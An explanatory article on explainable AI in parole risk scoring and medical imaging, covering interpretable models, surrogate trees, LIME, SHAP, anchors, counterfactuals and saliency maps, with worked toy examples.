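# Explaining AI decisions in parole and medicine, and the limits of explanation for very large models

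## The decisions, the models and what an explanation is for

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to explain why a computer model produced its output. The question matters most when the output can affect someone's liberty or health. In many jurisdictions, judges and parole boards consult a computed estimate of how likely a prisoner is to offend again, and software can estimate from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have fluid around the lungs. The prisoner or patient may want to know the reasons for the estimate, as may the judge or doctor who has to act on it. The engineers who built the model may also want to know, and they often cannot tell either.

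A model here is a formula that turns an input into an output. Engineers choose the general shape of the formula, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of known examples. One run of the model on one input is called a forward pass.

### Three kinds of model

The smallest models in use are risk scores, such as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use, and Louisiana's TIGER. They take a table of facts about a person, such as age, criminal history and answers to a survey, and produce a number, for example from one to ten, that represents the chance of another offence within a few years. They are trained on data about people who left prison in past decades. The textbook chapter *Explainability*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a scorecard with five factors that draw on only three facts: age at release,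 number of prior arrests, and whether any of those arrests was for a misdemeanour. Other scores take more than a hundred inputs. In both cases, each input has a meaning of its own, and a clerk can check it against the file.

An image classifier's inputs are instead the brightness values of pixels. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model*, trained several classifiers on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 brightness values, and returns one number for each of fourteen findings, such as a hernia or a thickened lung lining. The networks had between 7 million and 87 million parameters, and the most accurate had 22 million. DenseNet-121, a common baseline for chest X-rays, is at the small end, with 6.97 million according to *Trading Parameters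 for Accuracy in MambaVision for Chest Radiograph Classification* (2026). A radiologist can learn nothing from the brightness of one pixel, so an explanation has to refer to regions or shapes, which are not among the model's inputs.

A large language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for a South Korean government project, with a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. One forward pass gives the probability that each of these tokens comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 400-token summary takes about 400 forward passes, while the X-ray classifier needed one. Many language models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

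A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as DenseNet-121. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion, which can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a very thick case file. Both models route each token through a small selection of their parts, using 33 billion parameters in A.X K2 and 104 billion in Kimi K3, and the selection changes from token to token. Having access to the parameters is also not enough to know what they do. In a typical mid-sized language model, about half the parameters are in feed-forward layers, and according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page, exactly what those layers compute is a more open question than one might expect.

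The justice system uses language models mostly to read and write documents. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Assistants* page lists summarising case files among the uses of the general-purpose assistants it is giving to staff. Another AI tool summarised more than 1.2 million probation meetings between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). In Australia, an independent review of Tasmania's parole board covers any use of inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material in the board's cases, according to Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*. An official who reads a summary instead of the file bases the decision on what the summary contains, so it can matter a good deal why the model left something out.

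### Black boxes, readable models and explanations

A black box is a model that people cannot understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons: the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. Either can apply without the other. The developers of the language model Kimi K3 have published all 2.8 trillion of its parameters, but nobody can follow that many numbers. Conversely, a company could sell a five-line scorecard and keep its contents secret. A law that forced disclosure would let people understand the scorecard but not the language model.

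An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches its output. The scorecard in *Explainability* qualifies. In one example there, a 26-year-old white woman has three prior arrests, including one for a misdemeanour. She scores one point, for the misdemeanour, which is below the threshold, so the model predicts no further arrest. Anyone with the card can see that the model did not use her race or sex, and that it would have predicted another arrest if she had been 23 or had eleven prior arrests. How simple a model must be depends on the field, and Rudin declines to give one definition for all fields. For tables of facts, a short list of factors is a reasonable test, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. In other fields it may be enough to constrain the model in a way experts understand, for instance so that the estimated risk can only rise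 with the number of past offences.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods change the model's inputs and record how its output changes, without using its internals, so they work on secret models as well as complicated ones.

Both routes lead to knowledge about the model, but not yet about the world. The scorecard shows that being under 24 counts against a prisoner, but not whether it should, which is a question about the data and the people in it.

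Explanations also differ in whether they cover the whole model or a single decision. The difference hardly matters for the scorecard, because the card shows the whole model and a reader can work out any single decision from it in a minute. With a larger model, an explanation of the whole may not hold for every decision. For example, scores may depend mostly on prior arrests across all prisoners, although age made the difference for a particular man. When hundreds of factors interact, even a single decision can have several partial explanations that differ but are all correct.

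The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility causes the most trouble. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a model with a second component that is trained on human-written explanations to write its own. That component learns to write what people would write, but nothing in its training ties the text to the computation that produced the decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation that looks like nonsense at least puts the reader on guard. Human decision makers have the same weakness. A judge's written reasons are partly a narrative composed after the decision, though other people can still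 check them against the law.

Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people how plausible an explanation seems. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a large model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. Researchers use indirect tests instead. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

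### Four purposes

How good an explanation is depends on what it is used for. Developers mostly want to find faults in the model. A model can do very well on its test data by relying on a pattern that happens to hold in that data, and then fail in use. A developer who learns that a recidivism score depends on prisoners' height has found something to fix. The explanation can be highly technical, and a prisoner need not be able to understand it. Philosophers disagree about how much explanations add even for this purpose. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that some writers see them as a sanity check at best, and think that cleaner data or automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs would catch the same faults more efficiently.

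A judge or doctor has the model's advice on one case and has to decide how much weight to give it. An explanation helps if it leads them to follow good advice and override bad advice. One that only raises trust makes them more likely to follow both. Some of what they need to know is basic. The scorecard does not include the severity of the crime, which the judge is supposed to assess separately, and a judge who does not know this may not consider severity at all. A doctor needs to know what the number on the screen means. Seelaboyina and Khan trained the DenseNet network in two ways, and both versions ranked images with a finding above images without it about equally well. But the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of the findings by 0.39 on average in one version and by 0.014 in the other. A heat map of the pixels that mattered would not have shown doctors this problem.

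People subject to a decision have two further uses for an explanation, recourse and contestation. Recourse is what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Contestation means showing that a decision was wrong and getting it overturned. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct and tries to change the facts behind it, while a person contesting it believes that the facts already supported a decision in their favour.

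Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision. The record may contain a false entry that changes the outcome when corrected. The decision maker may have overlooked something about the person that outweighs the rest. Or several equally accurate models may decide the same person's case differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. If one such model would release a prisoner and another would hold him, the evidence does not favor either answer, and he stays in prison because the developers happened to pick the model that would hold him.

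A made-up case shows how an explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A parole board turns down a man of 32 because his risk score is just over its limit. The score depends partly on age and vocational training, and a clerk has mistyped his age as 22. According to an explanation method, his score would have fallen below the limit if he had completed a vocational course. This explanation is faithful, because the model's output does change when that entry changes. It is also plausible, and it gives him what he needs for recourse, because he can sign up for the course. But it is useless for contestation because it does not mention his age. He may spend a year lowering his score when correcting his age would have reversed the decision at once.

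Suppose the method had instead reported that the score treated him as 22 and would have been low at 32. He could appeal the error the same day. But if he really were 22, the report would give him nothing to act on, since he cannot make himself older.

Mistakes like the clerk's are probably common. Rudin calculates that if people mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all surveys for a score with over 130 inputs will contain at least one error (about 73% if the errors are independent). Huang and Grote conclude that "if this had been different" explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had hoped that this one type of explanation would help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones.

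### Four views on what to do

Wachter and colleagues, along with much of the research field, would keep black-box models and attach a separately produced explanation to their decisions. Rudin would use interpretable models instead wherever the stakes are high. Others hold that a model's tested performance on new cases is what justifies using it, and that if the testing is sound, it does not matter whether anyone can follow how the model reaches its decisions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh and others argue that people have a right to reasons from institutions, because people who do not know why a decision went against them cannot plan around it or speak up for themselves.

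Researchers can test much of what people disagree about. They can test whether post-hoc explanations describe what the model computes, and whether a readable model has to be less accurate, for tables of facts or for images. They can also test whether doctors and judges decide better when they have an explanation, and whether prisoners and patients can use one to change or overturn a decision. Methods designed for a hundred survey answers or fifty thousand pixels may not work on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and researchers can test that too. Experiments will not settle whether it wrongs a prisoner to decide his parole with an accurate model and give him no reasons.

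## The case for explaining a black box after the fact: surrogates, feature scores and counterfactuals

People who would keep the black box and explain it afterwards argue that black boxes are often more accurate than readable models. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US defence research agency, describes an "inherent tension" between how well a model predicts and how well people can explain it. Deep neural networks often predict best but are the hardest to explain, while decision trees are the easiest to explain but often predict less well. If so, a hospital that insists on a readable model will misdiagnose some patients whom a black box would have diagnosed correctly. DARPA gave no measurements of this trade-off. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) shows it in a graph labelled "notional", and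 Rudin argues that for many problems it doesn't exist.

A method that doesn't depend on a model's internals also has a practical advantage, because it works on any model, including future ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, want this property so that developers can compare very different models with one tool. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but say that people need a simpler approximation of a complex one. Wachter and colleagues add that a layperson could do little with the internal state of a network with millions of interacting variables. People need information they can act on, and a bank or a parole board can give them that without disclosing the model or its trade secrets.

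Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations help people decide whether to trust a model. People will not use a model they don't trust, and test accuracy is a poor basis for trust because the test data often share the faults of the training data. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and an explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can then use knowledge of flu that is not in the data to accept or reject the prediction.

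DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The programme had three strategies: building interpretable models, redesigning neural networks to learn more explainable features, and model induction. Only the third explains a finished model after the fact, by treating it as a black box and experimenting on it. DARPA's example was the system by Ribeiro and colleagues. The call also suggested techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which sounds much like plausibility without faithfulness. But the programme required its teams to test explanations on people, with a comparison group who saw none, and to measure whether users did their tasks better. The test problems came from intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles.

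### A model small enough to check by hand

The methods are easiest to compare on one made-up risk model with two yes/no inputs: whether a prisoner is young and whether he has many prior offences.

| Young | Many priors | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20 |
| yes | no | 30 |
| no | yes | 40 |
| yes | yes | 70 |

Suppose a parole board treats scores above 50 as high risk, and a young man with many priors wants to know why he scored 70. Youth alone adds 10 points and priors alone add 20, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points come from what statisticians call an interaction between the two.

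Anyone can read this model from the table, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. That makes it useful here, because readers can see exactly what each explanation method keeps and leaves out.

### Surrogate trees

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. It is trained on ordinary cases, but it learns to predict the black box's outputs instead of what happened to the people. The simplest surrogate here is a decision tree with one split, on priors. It gives 25 to anyone with few priors and 55 to anyone with many, the averages of the model's scores in each group. Its R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that it reproduces, is about 0.64. If the tree also splits each group by youth, it has four leaves and reproduces the model exactly. An exact tree for a model with 130 yes/no inputs, however, could need more than $10^{39}$ leaves.

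Researchers usually measure a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the black box. With the cut-off at 50, the one-split tree agrees with the model on three of the four kinds of prisoner. It disagrees on older men with many priors, whom it scores at 55 and the model scores at 40. If the four kinds are equally common, fidelity is 75%. If older men with many priors make up only 5% of prisoners, fidelity rises to 95%, even though the tree still disagrees with the model on all of them.

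Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced the best-known early method, TREPAN. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data because each split divides the training cases, leaving only a few for the lowest splits. Craven and Shavlik noticed that a surrogate can avoid this problem because the black box can label any number of generated cases. At each point in the tree, TREPAN generates cases that satisfy all the conditions above that point, labels them using the network and chooses the split that best separates those labels. It considers at least 1,000 cases before each split. It first expands the tree where the most cases arrive and the tree's predictions differ most often from the network's. It also allows splits of the form "at least two of these three conditions". In the example, the split "at least two of: young,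 many priors" reproduces every high-risk decision.

One test of TREPAN used data on 303 heart-disease patients, with 13 features recorded for each. The neural network diagnosed 84.5% of unseen patients correctly, and an ordinary decision tree trained on the same data managed 71.0%. TREPAN's tree got 81.8% and agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients, so it disagreed on about 18 of the 303. On the other three datasets, agreement with the network ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The result was strong for the method but slightly awkward, because a hospital could have replaced the network with the tree and lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the black box still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them.

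Of the many variants that followed, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) covers one that prunes the tree to keep fidelity high, others that build trees by simulated evolution, and several for imitating large collections of trees. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) estimated how the inputs are distributed among real people and sampled invented cases from that estimate within each branch. Their trees matched the black box more closely than ordinary trees on all twelve additional problems they tried. They also proved that, with enough samples and under mild conditions, the tree converges on the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data.

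Convergence was slow in practice, though. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, using 20,000 invented cases for each split, and compared the trees in pairs. On average only 67% of the corresponding nodes matched, so two developers who ran the same method on the same model would have got somewhat different rules.

The diabetes trees still showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the model rated people as lower risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor in the past year, who had probably advised them on diabetes too. A clinic that followed the model would have withdrawn preventive care from people who were doing well because of that care. Scores for the importance of each feature across all patients had missed this effect because it exists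 only within that subgroup. The black box performed poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.24, so the example better supports using explanations to find faults than keeping the black box.

A surrogate tree with high fidelity usually gives the same answer as the model, but it may reach that answer in a different way. If age and years since first arrest rise together, a tree that splits on age can match a model that uses only the date of first arrest.

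### LIME: a simple model around one case

A single decision tree that imitates a whole complicated model will be either too large to read or wrong about many people. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed imitating the model only near the case being explained, a method they called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

LIME starts by describing the case in terms that people understand, usually as a list of things that are present or absent. For a text these are words. For an image they are patches of similar pixels (the heat maps that result belong with the other saliency maps). It then makes thousands of variants by removing some of these things at random and runs the model on each variant. It gives each variant $z$ a weight according to its closeness to the original case $x$:

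$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, LIME fits a linear model $g$, a sum of one score per feature, to minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the black box and $z'$ is the present-or-absent description of $z$. A limit of $K$ features, often six or ten, keeps the list short. The program picks those features with a form of regression that shrinks weak scores to zero, and the scores that remain are the explanation.

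For the young man with many priors there are only four variants, including the original. If all four get equal weight, the best linear fit is

$$g = 15 + 20\,(\text{young}) + 30\,(\text{many priors})$$

The fit reaches an R² of about 0.93, but it gives him 65 instead of 70 because a plain sum can't represent an interaction. If each removed factor halves a variant's weight, the scores become 23.3 for youth and 33.3 for priors, and the fit gives him 67.8. If the weight falls off very steeply, the scores approach 30 and 40, which are the drops he would see if only one factor were removed. So the score for youth ranges from 20 to 30 points depending on $\sigma$, and nothing in the model determines which value of $\sigma$ is right.

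More features also introduce sampling error, because even 5,000 variants are a tiny fraction of those possible. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, note that LIME can give different results when rerun on the same case.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear fit will describe it well, although the user can measure and report the misfit. The method also cannot show reasons that don't correspond to any part it can remove. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs as retro responds to the tint of the whole image, so greying out patches one by one will not reveal the reason for the label.

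In experiments, LIME was good at exposing bad models. One classifier, trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier got only 57.3% right. A version trained on cleaned data got fewer of the test posts right, 88.6%, but 69.0% of the web pages. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers and mostly picked the one that did better on the web pages, even though its test accuracy was lower.

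They also built a deliberately bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Of 27 graduate students shown its predictions, 10 said they trusted it, and 3 did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is a nice demonstration, but the same students looked at the same ten pictures twice, and there was no comparison group that looked twice without explanations. And since the model was bad by design, the experiment could not show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a good one.

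### SHAP: dividing the score fairly

With LIME, the user chooses the weights. Lundberg and Lee wanted scores that follow from stated principles, and found them in game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

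The method adds the features one at a time, records how much the score rises at each step, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. If the young man's youth is added first, it raises his score from 20 to 30, and priors then raise it from 30 to 70. If priors are added first, they raise it from 20 to 40, and youth then raises it from 40 to 70. Youth therefore contributes an average of 20 points (10 in one order and 30 in the other), and priors contribute an average of 30 (40 and 20). The two averages sum to the 50 points between his score and the baseline of 20. Each feature is credited with its own effect plus half of the 20-point interaction.

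For a set $N$ of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the baseline must add up to the model's output for the case (local accuracy). An absent feature must get a score of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings do not guarantee local accuracy or consistency. In the example, the evenly weighted fit also gave scores of 20 and 30, but it started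 from 15, so the total was 65.

The formula requires the model's output for every combination of features, which is impossible for a long questionnaire. KernelSHAP gets around this by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. With $M$ features, it gives a combination of $s$ features the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

This is infinite when $s$ is 0 or $M$, so the fit has to pass exactly through the baseline and the actual score. In the example, it must start at 20 and end at 70, and the best such fit is 20 + 20 + 30. It fits the four cases less well than the plain linear fit, with an R² of about 0.86 instead of 0.93, because it misses both middle scores by 10. In exchange, the user gets an exact total for one person. When there are too many combinations, the program samples them.

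TreeSHAP, which *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced as TreeExplainer, works on decision trees and on models that add up the outputs of many trees, which are commonly used for tabular data. It uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values without the computing time doubling for each extra feature. It can also report interactions separately, which for the young man would mean 10 for youth, 20 for priors and 20 for the combination. Because it is fast, developers can run it on every person in a dataset and plot the results to see how the whole model behaves. It needs access to the trees, so outsiders cannot use it on a model whose owner keeps it secret.

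The proof that Shapley values are unique holds only after someone defines what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice matters in itself. The example defined "absent" as older and with few priors. Another option is to average over the prison population. If the four kinds of prisoner are equally common, the baseline becomes the average score of 40, and the Shapley values fall to 12.5 for youth and 17.5 for priors. Both sets of values are correct. The larger values compare the man with the lowest-risk prisoner, and the smaller ones compare him with the average prisoner. If a report gives only the values, he can't tell which comparison was used.

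When features are correlated, their scores also depend on how missing values are filled in. Lundberg and Lee used what one would expect given the known values, which means a feature the model ignores can still get a score. If a risk model never uses postcode but most people in one postcode have many prior convictions, knowing the postcode changes the expected risk score. To save computation, KernelSHAP usually assumes that features are independent, which gives an unused postcode a score of zero. But it also runs the model on combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of convictions.

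Shapley values also do not show how the man's score would change if something about him changed. The model gives an older man with the same record a score of 40, not the 50 he might expect from subtracting the 20 points for youth from his own 70. Another model could give a score of 20 for neither factor, 60 for youth alone, 70 for priors alone and 70 for both. His Shapley values would be the same under that model, 20 for youth and 30 for priors from a baseline of 20, but growing older would not lower his score.

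### Anchors: conditions that settle the decision

A list of scores also leaves it unclear which other people the explanation applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, saw this as a fault in their own earlier method. A reader who sees that "not" counted in favour of a film in "this movie is not bad" may expect it to do the same in "this movie is not very good". They proposed giving a rule instead. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case, that almost always produce the same decision whatever the other features are. Its precision is

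$$\text{prec}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr)$$

and they required at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of cases that satisfy the conditions. The program builds rules one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising at each stage. It runs the model on more invented cases until it is confident which rules pass, and returns the passing rule with the widest coverage.

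If the four kinds of prisoner are equally common, the anchor for the young man's high-risk label is "young and many priors", which has 100% precision and 25% coverage. "Many priors" alone is not an anchor, because only half of the prisoners with many priors are above the cut-off. For a prisoner with neither factor, "not young" alone guarantees a low-risk label and covers half the population.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried anchors on a recidivism model, a combination of 400 decision trees they trained on data about people released from prison in North Carolina. One rule predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions, because race and sex featured so prominently.

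In the same study, 26 students predicted what the model would do with new prisoners, answering only when very confident. Without explanations, they were right 83% of the time. After one explanation, they were right about 98% of the time with either LIME or an anchor, but those who had seen LIME answered for more than twice as many prisoners. After a second explanation, the LIME group was right only 73% of the time, while the anchor group was right 96% of the time. The LIME group's fall is hard to interpret because so few people took part, and the pattern was different on an income dataset. On that dataset, students were right 100% of the time after one anchor and 68% after one LIME explanation, but 87% after two anchors and 90% after two LIME explanations. Students answered faster with anchors on both datasets.

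An anchor's guarantee limits how many cases it can cover. In simulations on the recidivism model, the average anchor applied to fewer than 5% of prisoners, although ten well-chosen ones together covered about half. Anchors are narrowest for cases close to the cut-off, where almost any change flips the decision and the rule has to list nearly everything about the person. According to the Alan Turing Institute's page on the method, continuous facts such as age also have to go into bands first, and the edges can be arbitrary. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a decision, but doesn't show what would change it.

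### Counterfactuals: the nearest different decision

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to identify a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. Their standard example is a bank telling an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. This explains how the decision depends on facts about him without describing how the model works.

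They find such statements by minimisation. Training a model means holding the examples fixed and adjusting the parameters until the outputs are right. To find a counterfactual, the program holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the person, looking for a version $x'$ that gets the wanted output $y'$ and is as close as possible to the real person $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

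The first part penalises missing the target, and the program raises $\lambda$ until the miss is small enough. The second part is the distance

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies between people. Dividing by it means that a change of one year in age counts for little if ages vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, instead of their squares, favours answers that change a few features and leave the rest alone. The program starts from several random points, since it can get stuck, and the different answers it finds can serve as alternatives.

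For the young man, the target is a score below 50. The model would give him 40 if he were older and 30 if he had few priors, so either change is a valid counterfactual. The two changes are also equally distant when the four kinds of prisoner are equally common, but if more than half of all prisoners have few priors, the median absolute deviation for that factor is zero and the distance is undefined. A board that reports only one valid change is accurate but hides that the other would also have been enough.

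The choice of distance also mattered in their test on American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, on data known to produce bias against black students. With a plain squared distance, the program gave impossible grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6, and races halfway between black and white. With the distance above, and with race restricted to the two recorded values, it produced usable sentences. For example, one black student would have had an average predicted grade if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

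All the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, and none of those for white students did. A white student would therefore have learned only about the exam, even though the same network was using race. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it had no effect. They expect large statistical studies to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

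Their method has no causal model. For one woman in a diabetes dataset, it gave the risk score she would have if her insulin level were 154.3, as though insulin could change while her glucose and weight stayed the same. A counterfactual describes what the model would do with different entries, not whether a person could ever have those entries or would be healthier with them. The young man, for example, can get older but cannot undo his convictions. Wachter and colleagues accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need causal knowledge, but they think that building a causal model and explaining it to laypeople would be too much to demand.

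### What one explanation rules out

Each of these methods gives some exact information, but that may not be enough for a person to learn how the model treats other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) treats this question mathematically. It considers a person who knows what type of model made a decision, such as a decision tree, and has seen the decision. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation narrows down what the model could do with other cases more than the decision alone does.

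Shapley values pass this test for the toy model. Given the baseline and the man's score, they imply that priors alone must score exactly 10 points more than youth alone, which excludes most possible models. But Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP values and anchors are not informative about decision trees on ordinary numerical inputs if the trees can be of any depth. Counterfactuals are not informative about smooth functions in general. In both cases, this is largely because a flexible enough model can satisfy the explanation at one point and behave in any way elsewhere. A finite number of explanations does not help either. The methods become informative when the model is known to be simple or steady, for instance when a tree has few levels or when a small change in input can cause only a small change in output.

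This result undermines the hope of certifying an arbitrary black box by explaining its decisions one at a time. It is weaker evidence about how well the methods work in practice, where models may be more stable than an arbitrary model has to be. Researchers can test the faithfulness of explanations there directly. The result also suggests a remedy, which is to provide each explanation with a guarantee about how stable the model is.

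### What developers use them for

SHAP and LIME are the two most widely adopted methods, according to Zia and Malik, and developers mostly use them to check their own models. A typical problem they find is data leakage, where the training data contain a clue that will be missing or meaningless once the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model's reliance on the ID number is very hard to see in a table of raw predictions, but an explanation would rank the ID number as the most important feature.

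Developers of text classifiers, such as those that flag hate speech, use these methods to see which words led to a decision, though this takes far more computation for very large language models. Günther and colleagues list other proposed uses, including detecting discrimination, advising people on recourse and complying with the European Union's AI Act.

Even correct feature scores can be unreadable when plotted. Zia and Malik tested the standard SHAP and LIME plots in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The plotting software reversed the words or broke them into separate letters, and when a text-recognition program read the labels, the character error rate was between 82% and 98%.

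Günther and colleagues think a misleading explanation may do little harm in debugging but more in legal or safety-critical settings. A developer who suspects that a model relies on ID numbers can delete the column and retrain the model to see what changes. The young man with the score of 70 has no access to the model, so if his letter says "youth 20, priors 30", he cannot check what an older man with his record would have scored.

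## Saliency maps and what they show in medical images

An X-ray with 50,000 pixels has too many feature scores to read as a list, so programs draw the scores over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. A hospital can show this map beside the model's prediction, hoping that someone will notice when the bright areas are in the wrong place. LIME and SHAP can also make these maps. The three methods below are usually faster but need access to the network's internals.

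### How a heat map is made

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how much the score for a class would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is called the gradient. A program can compute it for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network, much as it does in training. For an image $I_0$ and a class score $S_c$, the value of the map at pixel $(i,j)$ is

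$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

A bright pixel means that a small change there would change the score a lot. The map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall, or how much the pixel contributed to the image's actual score.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that a gradient-based saliency map can miss important parts of an image when the model's score levels off. Suppose the score for some disease rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a patch rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 if the patch gets any brighter. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, so the map is dark at the patch that produced the diagnosis.

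Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and changes it gradually into the real image $x$, adding up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the brightness difference of 2 gives 1, the whole score. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. A bright pixel in the map now means it accounts for a large share of that difference.

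Integrated gradients are related to Shapley values but can give different answers. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and those inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. The scores also depend on the baseline. A pixel exactly as dark as the baseline always scores zero, however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an ordinary chest X-ray, so a black baseline seems a poor choice for a model that detects a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

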